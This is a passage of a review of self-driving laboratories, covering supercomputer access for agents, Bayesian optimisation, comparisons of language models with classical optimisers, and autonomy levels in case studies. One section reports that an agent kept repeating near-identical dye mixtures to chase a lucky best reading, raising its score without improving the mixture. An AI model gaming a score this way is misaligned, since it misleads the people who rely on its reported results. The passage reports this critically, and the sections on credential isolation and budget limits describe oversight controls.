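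In that case, as at SLAC and the Berkeley beamline, people read the result and decided what to do. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) describes an experiment at MAX IV, a synchrotron in Sweden, in which an optimisation program on a remote computer, rather than a person, chose the next measurement. The team reserved a GPU node for all of its time at the beamline. It also kept the optimiser separate from the software that controls the beamline, and let instructions pass between them in only one direction. This separation prevented new software for one experiment from breaking the controls for the next group.

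Faster instruments will tighten these deadlines. SLAC's upgraded laser can fire up to a million pulses a second, so a 15-second delay at full rate would cover 15 million pulses. A scanner at the Swiss Light Source can record up to 1,000 three-dimensional images a second, and *Live Reconstruction in Ultra-fast Dynamic Synchrotron CT* (Qu, 2026) reports software that reconstructs them as fast as the detector delivers data. Berkeley Lab says its automation projects include specifying targets for telescopes, but it gives no response times.

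### Linking facilities without a common interface

The US Department of Energy is joining its instruments, networks and computers through a programme called the Integrated Research Infrastructure. The programme supports test projects and brings together staff from the laboratories, and the newer American Science Cloud builds on some of the same work. DIII-D is one of the programme's "pathfinder" projects. Nazikian says in *From Urgent HPC to Interactive Digital Twins* that the project has two services in regular use. One runs CAKE at NERSC, and the other uses Argonne's computers to map where the reactor's heating beams deposit their power.

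Much of the work has involved changing rules. Supercomputing centres traditionally give accounts to individuals, who log in themselves. Argonne created service accounts that belong to an experiment, so the analysis does not depend on one researcher's login. At Oak Ridge, SLAC's users can complete multi-factor authentication once and then give their software a token. Etz and colleagues point out that maintenance has to be scheduled around experiments, since a routine shutdown could take away a visiting team's only days at an instrument.

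Programs still have to connect to each supercomputing centre differently. NERSC has its Superfacility interface, Oak Ridge is developing one called S3M, and Argonne accepts work through Globus Compute. *Building the Palmetto API* (2026) lists other interfaces in Göttingen, Texas and Switzerland. Behind these interfaces, some machines use the scheduler Slurm and others use PBS. Abramov and colleagues had to write separate adapters for NERSC and Argonne, even though both belong to the same government department.

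In Europe, the UNICORE software offers one interface to several supercomputing centres, including Jülich in Germany and CINECA in Italy. According to *Unifying von-Neumann HPC and Neuromorphic Acceleration via the EBRAINS Research Infrastructure* (2026), a researcher can send the same job description to a different site by changing an address and a name. The published example still passes along a script written for the Slurm scheduler, so the common interface does not hide every difference between sites.

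Even with a common interface, the instrument, the network and the supercomputer would still need to be available at the same time. Rogers and colleagues list this "co-scheduling" among the remaining problems. In one of their tests, staff started the programs at SLAC by hand and coordinated with colleagues over the control room's video call.

### When agents submit the jobs

A person who submits a job can check the queue, notice a mistake and leave while the job runs, but an agent needs software to do each of these things. If the agent runs on a supercomputer's login node, the shared computer from which people submit jobs, it can slow that node for everyone. Some centres have restricted the use of agents there.

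Diamond Agent, which Xie and colleagues built, runs outside the four supercomputers it uses and reaches them through Globus Compute. The agent can choose the next calculation and interpret the result, but ordinary code with fixed rules controls access and spending, including whether and where a job may run.

The user's passwords, keys and tokens never enter the language model's prompt. The agent requests an operation, other software carries it out with the user's permission, and the agent receives only the result. The model therefore can't reveal a key in its output or copy one into a program. It can still misuse an operation the user has allowed, so delegated permissions need to be narrow.

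Budgets work similarly. The user sets how much of the allocation at each centre a task may use, and the rules exclude any option predicted to exceed that limit. The agent may propose a range of resources, such as 4 to 64 processor cores, but it can't override a limit. When the team deliberately requested an impossible amount of memory, the rules rejected the request at every site. *LARA* (2026), which gives agents access to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, also lets the agent call a simulation in a "dry-run" mode, which validates the job with less computation before the full calculation.

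Agents also have to wait for jobs to finish, and keeping a language model active to check every five minutes would waste money. In two trials, Diamond's agents went inactive for 37 and 84 minutes and resumed when the results arrived. The team calculated that checking every five minutes would have taken 8 and 17 calls to the model.

Failures are harder to handle, because a job may still run after the system loses contact with the supercomputer. When the team cut off one endpoint as a test, the system sent a replacement job to another machine 34 seconds after detecting the loss. Once the first endpoint reconnected, the system cancelled the older job. Otherwise both jobs might have run, wasting computing time. If the job were an instruction to a robot, running it twice could use up a scarce sample.

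The evidence that Diamond chooses the right machine is mixed. The team sent identical test jobs to several machines at once in 19 rounds, then compared Diamond's choice with the fastest. Diamond's median delay was 4 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for always using the same machine, but its average delay was 536 seconds because a few larger jobs waited a long time. Choosing the shortest queue gave a better average completion time. The test jobs only idled for three to five minutes, so the test measured scheduling, not the movement of large datasets.

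### Recording how a result came about

A workflow that crosses several centres is difficult to repeat unless someone has recorded its parts. Wilkinson and colleagues at Oak Ridge recommend sharing a workflow's components separately, and in November 2025 they found that their centre already had most of what this requires. It could store code and data, issue DOIs, and use a tool called FlowCept to record how a workflow ran, but it had no registry of components.

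The public registry WorkflowHub is free, but its users could not yet search for components that run on Oak Ridge's unusual hardware. WorkflowHub also reveals that private components exist, which some projects can't allow. The report therefore proposes an internal registry and suggests that the centre might eventually make computing time conditional on sharing. It also recommends that records cover the supercomputer as well as the software.

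An ordinary provenance record shows that one program produced a file and another program read it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that when a model chooses the workflow's path, the record must also explain why the workflow took that path. Suppose a closed loop makes a sample because a surrogate model predicted that it would have high conductivity. To trace that choice, a researcher needs the model's version, input and stated uncertainty, as well as the rule that turned the prediction into an instruction.

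*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends a general web standard for provenance to record the decisions of language-model agents. Its example is a 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge, where an agent uses the results from one layer to make a decision that affects the next. The record links each decision to the agent's prompt, the data it received and the model's output. If a layer is defective, an engineer can follow these links back through earlier layers to find where the error began. However, the explanation in the model's output may not be the actual reason for the decision.

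## How the system chooses the next experiment

A laboratory that can make eight samples a day from thousands of possible recipes needs a rule for choosing which to make. The A-Lab's cost function for sodium conductors was one such rule, but it relied on the chemistry of a single family of crystals. According to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025), the most widely used general method is Bayesian optimisation, which works for almost any set of candidates as long as each test returns a number.

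A surrogate model predicts a value, μ, for every untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score. The program then adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and scores the remaining candidates again.

### The surrogate

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar candidates give similar results. With a single noise-free measurement, its prediction for a new candidate is:

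μ = m + r(y − m)

σ = s√(1 − r²)

Here m and s are the average and spread set in the model before any measurement, and y is the measured result. The correlation r is close to 1 for a candidate very similar to the measured one and falls towards 0 as the two become less similar.

Suppose m is 8, s is 2 and the first recipe scores 10. For a close variant with r = 0.9, the model predicts 9.8 with an uncertainty of 0.87. For a very different recipe with r = 0.1, it predicts 8.2 with an uncertainty of 1.99, so the measurement provides almost no information about that recipe. With more measurements, the arithmetic involves matrices, but the principle is the same.

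The result depends on how people describe the candidates, because the description determines which ones count as similar. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) used a Gaussian process to search for the best of 81 ceramics that change shape in an electric field. The search took about 37 tests on average when the process used 15 features of each ceramic, but about 18 when it used only the eight that describe composition. Random choice took 40.

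### Expected improvement

Always testing the candidate with the highest prediction would keep a program close to what it already knows. The most common alternative is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

- f* is the best result so far.
- μ and σ are the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty for the candidate.
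- z is the predicted gain over f*, in units of the uncertainty.
- Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, which here equals the probability that the candidate beats f*.
- φ(z) is the height of that curve at z.

Suppose the best result so far is 10, and the program must choose between two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction μ | 10.5 | 9.5 |
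| Uncertainty σ | 0.2 | 2 |
| z | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Φ(z) | 0.994 | 0.401 |
| φ(z) | 0.018 | 0.387 |
| EI | 0.5 × 0.994 + 0.2 × 0.018 ≈ 0.50 | −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387 ≈ 0.57 |

The program chooses B, although its predicted value for B is lower than for A and below the current best of 10. A is almost certain to beat 10, but only by about half a point. B has a 40% chance of beating 10 and about a 10% chance of exceeding 12. Even if B falls short, the result adds data in a region where the program had little.

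The choice is sensitive to σ. If B's uncertainty were 1.5 instead of 2, B would score only 0.38 and the program would try A, so a surrogate with unreliable error bars will lead the laboratory to run the wrong experiments.

Other acquisition functions can select a different candidate from EI. One ranks candidates by the probability of any improvement, however small, and would pick A. Another, the upper confidence bound, adds μ to a multiple of σ that someone has to choose. If the multiple is 1, B scores higher (11.5 to 10.7), but if it is 0.5, A does (10.6 to 10.5).

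Bayesian optimisation is one form of active learning. Another form aims for an accurate model rather than a record result, so the program can test the candidate with the largest σ. It would then test a candidate with a prediction of 2 and a σ of 3 before A or B, even though that candidate's expected improvement is almost zero.

### Batches, trade-offs and limits

The A-Lab's furnace holds eight samples, so choosing one recipe at a time would leave seven places empty. The eight highest-scoring recipes often make a poor batch because they are nearly identical. A common remedy is to pick the best recipe, assume its result matches the prediction, refit the surrogate and pick again. The assumed result lowers the surrogate's uncertainty about similar recipes, so the next pick is more likely to be a different kind of recipe. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a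 mobile robot that used a batched search over ten variables to look for a better photocatalyst.

Many experiments have more than one goal. In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an agent, Óptima, that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation, and used it to run a light-driven reaction. They wanted a high yield and a high "green score", which rewards using less reagent, catalyst and light. One experiment gave a yield of 15.2% with a green score of 100, and another gave 48.5% with a green score of 82.5. Neither beats the other on both goals. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on every goal.

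A program can measure progress by the area under the front. For these two results, the area is 15.2 × 100 + (48.5 − 15.2) × 82.5, or about 4,267. A later experiment with a yield of 58.8% and a green score of 74.4 adds (58.8 − 48.5) × 74.4, or about 766. The acquisition function can rank candidates by how much area each is likely to add.

Simulations can reduce the number of physical tests. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a search for tough structures in which a surrogate that started with simulated results needed a tenth as many experiments as one that started without them. The multi-stage method from the 2025 paper also uses measurements taken partway through an experiment, so a program can abandon a poor sample before the final test. The length of each experiment also matters. If A takes one hour and B takes three, A offers an expected improvement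 of 0.50 per hour and B only 0.19.

The program can account for a limit, such as a maximum pressure, by multiplying a candidate's score by the probability that it stays within the limit. If that probability is 80% for B and 100% for A, B's score falls to 0.46 and the program tries A. This is reasonable when a violation only wastes a sample. Dangerous experiments need to be blocked whatever their score, because a high enough score could otherwise outweigh a small chance of an explosion. In Müller and colleagues' chemistry campaign, separate software rejected any conditions that the equipment did not support, and a technician had to certify the vial layout before a reaction could begin.

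A loop also needs a rule for when to stop. It may stop when it reaches a target, exhausts its budget or has no remaining candidate with enough expected improvement to justify a test. It can also stop after a run of failures. Óptima's chemistry campaign was set to halt after five consecutive results with no detectable product, because a broken instrument would be a more likely explanation than five bad recipes.

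### How many experiments does it save?

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the program needs. Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 estimates of this factor, which ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

The review's conclusion describes this as a speed-up over random sampling, but its table also includes comparisons with regular grids, people and other optimisers. For the 19 figures that use random sampling as the baseline, the median speed-up is fivefold. Most of the benchmarks used old data rather than new experiments, and only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories in the review reported any benchmark.

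The same campaign can give very different figures for the program's advantage over a grid search. In a search for tough structures, the program needed 18 times fewer experiments than the grid to match the grid's best result, and 56 times fewer to match the program's best result. For the same number of experiments, the toughness the program achieved was at most about 1.2 times the grid's.

The difficulty of the task also limits how large the factor can be. If one candidate in ten is good enough, seven random picks have a better than even chance of including one, so even a program that succeeds on its first pick has a factor of only about seven. If one in a hundred is good enough, random search needs 69 picks, so the factor can reach about 69. This helps explain why the reported factors tend to rise with the number of variables.

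Comparisons with people are rarer and more informative. Adesiji and colleagues describe one in which 50 chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each chose experiments to raise the yield of the same reaction. The results came from existing laboratory measurements. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry and the optimiser had none to use. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

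### Hypotheses from language models

The chemists' early lead is the main reason for bringing in language models, which are trained on much of the written knowledge of chemistry. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) give the model the goal, all the permitted ingredients and conditions, and, in each round, every result so far. They prompt it to analyse the trends, form a hypothesis about which factors matter, explain its reasoning and recommend the next experiments.

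Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast, needed a purpose-built model of its subject to propose hypotheses. A language model can instead draw on what it learned in training or on papers supplied with the question. Converting papers into a form that a loop can use is still laborious. In *An Autonomous Scientific Knowledge Generation Framework for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Datta (2026) collected about 1,000 papers on materials whose optical properties change in an electric field. The demonstration processed eight of them into 29 records, merged those into seven, and stopped before proposing any material.

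The proposals must then be ranked, and Demir and colleagues tested two ways of having a language model do it. In the first, the model was given every remaining candidate in one list and picked one. In the second, it picked a winner from each group of 20, then compared the winners in the same way until one was left. The second method takes about 50 calls to the model to choose a single experiment from 920 candidates. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose from lists of up to 312 steels in random order, it picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 places, so a candidate's position in a long list affected its chances.

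*AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026) uses acquisition functions to propose candidates and language models to choose which to test first. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a general language model as the surrogate, which supplies both the prediction and its uncertainty.

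### Agents against classical optimisers

An agent can write a convincing analysis of its results without using them to choose the next experiment. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this by shuffling which result went with which experiment before showing them to the agent. The agent chose 640 genes to test over five rounds, looking for those that affect how a cell behaves, and its prompt asked it to reflect on the results before each choice. On one dataset, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 59 such genes with the true results and 58 with the shuffled ones. Random choice would have found about 23, so the agent's prior knowledge helped, but it learned essentially nothing from the experiments.

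MacKnight and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about language models in the same month. They compared 18 models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions for which chemists had already measured every combination. The best models matched or beat the optimiser on the five sets with a single goal, but the optimiser did better on the sixth, which had two goals. One of the five was so easy that random choice typically came close to a perfect score. The models might have seen some of this published data in training, though they did well on a recent set that was unlikely to be in their training data.

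*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that language models should be compared with strong classical methods rather than random search. Demir and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline matters. The table gives the average number of tests that language models needed to find the best candidate when they chose from the whole list.

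| Task | Candidates | Random choice | Gaussian process with EI | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic alloys: rotation of reflected light | 921 | 462 | 8 | 27 |
| Magnetic alloys: resistance to demagnetisation | 921 | 448 | 92 | 195 |
| Strength of steels | 312 | 159 | 43 | 44 |
| Shape change of ceramics | 81 | 40 | 18 | 14 |

Every language model beat random choice on every task, but the classical method won three of the four. With groups of 20 instead of the full list, the best language model also won on steels, with 33 tests, but another model did much worse. The team used open-weight models with their reasoning mode turned off, so the table probably understates what current agents can do.

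*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that used a real robot to compare a stronger agent, Claude Opus 5, with a Bayesian optimiser. Each had to find a mixture of red, yellow and blue dyes and water that absorbed light in the same way as a target. The agent could write and run code, but the prompt called the quantities x and y, so the agent could not draw on knowledge of colour. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The optimiser took 21 and 34 for the first two and had not matched the third after 48.

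The agent was clearly learning from the results, unlike the agents that Gupta and colleagues tested. It is less clear how far it beat Bayesian optimisation, because each method was run only once per target. The optimiser also began with 12 random mixtures, whereas the agent began with an even mixture and the four pure liquids. The agent led by 11 mixtures on each of the first two targets, about the length of that random start. It also fitted curves that level off at high concentrations, which suits dyes better than a general assumption of smoothness. The agent had access to Bayesian optimisation software but never used it.

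Agents have done less well on harder chemistry. In July 2026, Yeow, Xiao, Müller and colleagues compared a language model with a team of chemists in a search over 25 variables, with 160 experiments for each side (*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*). They report that the chemists tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs with the model. The model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. However, it needed only about one hour of reasoning, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists.

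Combining language models with Bayesian optimisation looks like the safer choice. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that hybrids beat Bayesian optimisation alone on a hydrogen-production problem with ten variables and a simulated game of pétanque with seven. A language model alone sometimes beat the hybrids, particularly when it chose one experiment at a time. Across these studies, prior knowledge helps most at the start and in familiar chemistry, while a statistical model is more dependable once there are results to learn from.

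### Is optimisation discovery?

Adesiji and colleagues begin with the need to discover materials faster, then measure how quickly programs find the best point in a predefined space. Much of the field treats this kind of optimisation as discovery. There is a good case for doing so, because chemists who find a catalyst far better than any known one have discovered something, even if they used a formula to choose it. An optimisation program also guided the loop that made the new compound Rb₃BiI₆.

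Standard Bayesian optimisation searches only the space it is given, so a program given three dyes will never suggest a fourth. Óptima reached this limit when a team used it to mix ethanol and a detergent so that a drop would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The best mixture gave 67.8 degrees, at the highest ethanol concentration the equipment could make, so more optimisation with the same two ingredients was unlikely to help.

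The program also optimises whatever measure it is given. Qin and colleagues' robot measured each mixture at only three wavelengths of light. For the second target, the agent and the optimiser both matched the target's measurements, but their liquids were visibly different colours, so at least one did not match the target colour.

The same experiment scored each campaign by its best single reading. Once the agent had concluded that only random noise separated its mixtures from the target, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. With normally distributed noise, the best of 16 repeated readings averages about 1.8 standard deviations better than the true value. The agent was following its instructions, but repeating readings could improve the score without improving the mixture.

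A poor measure can also favor a useless candidate. In a computational search for laser materials, Óptima's Pareto front included a rigid molecule that would emit almost no light, because rigidity counted as a separate goal. In another search, for molecules with an unusual reversed order of energy levels, a calculation that needed little computing power ranked the candidates well but failed to reproduce the reversal that made them interesting.

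A better measure would have fixed most of these examples, but they show that much of the scientific judgement goes into choosing the space and the measure, and a standard optimiser chooses neither. It is also not designed to look for explanations. A loop designed to do so would choose experiments for which competing hypotheses predict different results. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a conductivity of 4 at both 300 and 400 degrees, and another predicts 4 at 300 degrees and 7 at 400. The loop would test at 400 degrees, where the predictions differ, even if neither result would exceed the highest conductivity found so far.

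*From execution loop to reasoning loop in autonomous materials research* (2026) makes a similar distinction and credits the field with real progress in running experiments and searching for better settings. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

### Agents that revise the search

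People building agents reply that the search space and the measure no longer have to stay fixed. Müller and colleagues give the most detailed evidence. In a computational search for porous materials that separate xenon from krypton, the agent Óptima found that only 420 of the 2,800 nominal combinations of building blocks could form a structure. It stopped searching the original list, built a new one from compatible parts and carried over its earlier successes. In a search for phosphorus compounds that help nickel catalysts work, it identified one of its goals as uninformative and recommended stopping.

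Óptima also corrected a mistake in how it recorded failures. In the contact-angle experiment, a program written by its specialist agent recorded every failed test as 180 degrees, the worst possible value. After one failure, a mixture the equipment could not make, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, at 30 to 36% ethanol and close to the best results so far, happened because a lamp had shifted slightly. The lighting fault therefore steered the surrogate away from a promising region. Óptima eventually recognised that failed measurements are missing data rather than bad results, and proposed a new campaign that started from the 18 valid measurements.

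An ordinary optimiser cannot do this, but the improvements were modest. The revised search for porous materials raised the best overall score from 0.487 to 0.502. *Autocata* (2026) describes an agent that reformulated a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into methanol, but nobody has yet made the candidate catalysts.

People also kept control of the larger decisions. The operator approved the changes to the contact-angle campaign and decided when the chemistry campaign should stop pursuing the green score and maximise yield alone. Óptima wrote the formula for that score itself after the operator asked for greener conditions, and its weighting closely matched one that chemists had designed for earlier work. When Óptima pursued yield alone, it reached 58.8% in 23 experiments. A campaign directed by people on the same equipment reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, and had reached 63.9%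 when its spending on materials equalled Óptima's.

Agents can now revise how a search represents its candidates, handles failures and measures success. There is much less evidence that they can replace the scientific question with a better one and then show in the laboratory that the new question was worth asking. At the end of the contact-angle experiment, Óptima recommended repeating the measurements and trying different ingredients, but the team had run out of time and the campaign ended.

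## Laboratories that already run closed loops

Several laboratories now run closed loops with real robots, but calling them autonomous gives little idea of how much work people still do. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, place the A-Lab in Berkeley at the fourth of five levels of autonomy. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses a different scale and places the A-Lab at level 5, full autonomy. It also argues that level 5 is too risky for national facilities shared by many research groups, because a failure there is expensive and every group's experiment is different.

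### One scale and five questions

Ross King's group built Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes a single scale based on how much people intervene.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Runs the calculations and searches that people request | Everything else |
| 1. Task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
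| 2. Workflow | Links several tasks and may propose experiments | Select, approve or carry information between steps |
| 3. Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4. Research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
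| 5. Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself |

The A-Lab fits level 3, since people choose the family of materials and what the robots are allowed to do. A higher level does not mean better science, since, as King notes, a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

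These levels also leave out who repairs a broken robot. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* treats recovery from failure as part of the evidence for autonomy, along with the authority to act, feedback and constraints. It therefore helps to ask of each system who sets the goal, who chooses the experiment, who handles the materials, who repairs faults and who judges the result.

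### Yeast experiments at Chalmers

After Adam, King's group built Eve, a robot scientist for drug discovery. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that it had updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). A paper from that summer, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments.

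The system began with a database of about 60,000 facts about brewer's yeast. One program searched the database for logical patterns, and a statistical model linked those patterns to the amounts of amino acids in yeast cells. For example, strains with low resistance to lithium tended to contain less arginine, which suggested that extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium. The process produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the software selected the one with the highest weight for each amino acid it investigated.

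OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote several experimental plans for each hypothesis. A second agent picked the best plan, and a third turned it into a machine-readable file. Robots filled the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared extracts for a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules partly by their mass.

The team reports testing nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data it already had. The yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases, changed in the opposite direction in three and showed no clear change in three. In the three successful cases, arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected the yeast against formic acid. Arginine did not protect the yeast from lithium.

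Each hypothesis also proposed that the added nutrient would change the cells' resistance by building up inside them. The results supported both the predicted effect and this explanation only for arginine and caffeine. Glutamate and aminoadipate did not clearly build up, so those two experiments found real effects but did not support the explanation.

Only the aminoadipate hypothesis came from an earlier result in the campaign. A statistical model of the first formic acid experiment ranked the molecules associated with better growth, and aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. The published work therefore contains one complete loop, which is much less feedback than in a typical optimisation campaign, but the system was testing explanations, which a standard optimiser does not do.

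People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some of the plates, carried files between machines that were not on a network, and reviewed every plan for safety. On King's scale, the choice of experiments fits level 3, but the approvals and manual file transfers fit level 2.

### GPT-5 and a commercial laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, runs a "cloud laboratory", whose robots take instructions over the internet. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how Ginkgo and OpenAI connected the laboratory to GPT-5 to reduce the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method is to mix the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA that encodes the protein, then add salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness of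 the mixture.

GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each, and the robots made every recipe four times. The results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next set, for a total of six rounds in six months. The paper's totals are inconsistent. Its results section reports 29,527 recipes on 480 plates, while its discussion reports 36,000 on more than 580. The counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008.

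The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per litre. These figures come from small tubes, which the team tested by hand. The same recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the plates. The loop was therefore optimising recipes under conditions quite different from those that produced the best figures, so the team retested the best recipes in larger formats.

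It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Staff had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, six reached amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

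Software checked each design before the robots ran it, for example that the reagents were available and the volumes possible. Because some designs would fail this check, the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed. Of the 480 plates that ran, the team found two with fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well received only glucose and ribose. Smith and colleagues cite the two plates as evidence that such errors were rare, but the count leaves out designs that the software had rejected.

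Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that control the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. The system is clearly level 3, because GPT-5 chose thousands of recipes but people defined the problem and the possible actions.

### Argonne's simulation agents

In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory announced a system of AI agents that works entirely in simulation (*Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*, 2026). The paper behind it, *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025), appeared the previous December. The agents run molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate how the atoms in a material move under the forces between them. They build the starting arrangement of atoms, set up and run the simulation, and analyse the output.

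Setting up such simulations normally takes an expert who knows several specialised programs. Argonne National Laboratory presents the agents as a way for novices to use those programs. Vriza and colleagues kept a person in control of the process, which makes the system level 2. The team developed the agents and ran the simulations on the Carbon cluster at Argonne's nanoscale materials centre.

*Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026) describes a related system that works at a larger scale. A planning agent splits a question into independent simulations, other agents launch them on a supercomputer, and an analyst agent combines the results into an answer for the user. The system is a closed loop only if the planner uses that answer to choose more simulations.

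Simulation agents don't handle physical materials, so they can do much more work without someone standing by. But an error in the assumed forces between atoms will affect every result, and running another simulation with the same forces will not reveal it.

### The Shanghai "research factory"

The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science launched Golab in July 2026 with a company it had incubated. 李 and 王 (2026) report the builders' account in a Chinese newspaper article, *零人工介入！上海发布国内首个“超级科研工厂”* ("Zero human intervention! …"). An AI model trained on more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations proposes what to make. Robots then carry out the reaction and separate the product, and the results go back to the model. The system also records failed experiments so that a language model can analyse them.

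The builders launched Golab with a livestream planned for five days and nights, during which it was to work on 100 research problems. The article, published while the livestream was still running, gives no success rate or results for any of the problems. It also doesn't say who refills the ingredients or what happens when a robot fails. A livestream can show that nobody touches the equipment on camera, but it is weak evidence that nobody intervened remotely or prepared the materials beforehand.

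Even by the builders' account, scientists still supply the idea, so Golab would be at level 3. The first laboratory opened in June 2026, and the builders plan to open a second, of nearly 3,000 square metres, in early 2027. The claim would be much easier to assess with measurements from the 100 problems and a log of every human action.

### Who does the work

| System | Sets the goal | Chooses experiments | Handles materials | Repairs faults | Judges results | Level |
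|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | People | Software, with a human safety check | Robots, with some manual steps | Software redoes invalid plans; physical repairs not described | Statistical software, then people | 2–3 |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, within fixed limits | Robots, which staff load | Staff | GPT-5, then people | 3 |
| Argonne agents | People | Agents, under human control | None to handle | People can step in | Agents, then people | 2 |
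| Golab, according to its builders | People | AI | Robots | Not described | AI | 3 |

In these four laboratories, software now chooses many of the experiments and judges some of the results. People still set every goal, and none of the laboratories has shown that it can repair its own physical faults.

### Why physical work is hard to automate

Robots handle liquids more easily than powders, which clump, cling to surfaces and flow differently in damp air, so the same movement can deliver a different amount each time. The A-Lab makes ceramics from powders, but a new laboratory at the University of Nottingham in England starts with liquids. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes two robotic arms that prepare a solution, transfer it for heating in a furnace and retrieve the cooled sample. The materials could protect aircraft engine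 parts from heat. Software uses earlier results to suggest new compositions, but the robotic sequence in the article does not include measuring the sample. Tanvir Hussain, a professor at Nottingham, said that a key challenge was making robots work reliably across different stages, particularly when combining liquid handling with high temperatures.

Purification is difficult because a reaction usually leaves the product mixed with solvent, by-products and unused ingredients. A chemist chooses how to separate them after seeing what has formed, and a new compound may need a new method. The Chalmers robots handled only yeast samples, so they could extract molecules with one fixed procedure of hot ethanol, shaking and filtering. The Ginkgo campaign avoided purification during screening because a machine could measure the glowing protein while it was still in the mixture. If Golab can purify many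 different products without human help, that would be a more important advance than another robot that mixes liquids.

Solids that form in a liquid can clog narrow tubes and needles or change how much a machine dispenses. In the first round at Ginkgo, GPT-5 noted that repeated measurements of the same recipe could vary by more than 40%. Staff tested the liquids by hand and found the remedy. They diluted some ingredients, replaced another with a version less likely to form solids, and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline to keep the tyrosine dissolved. The median variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

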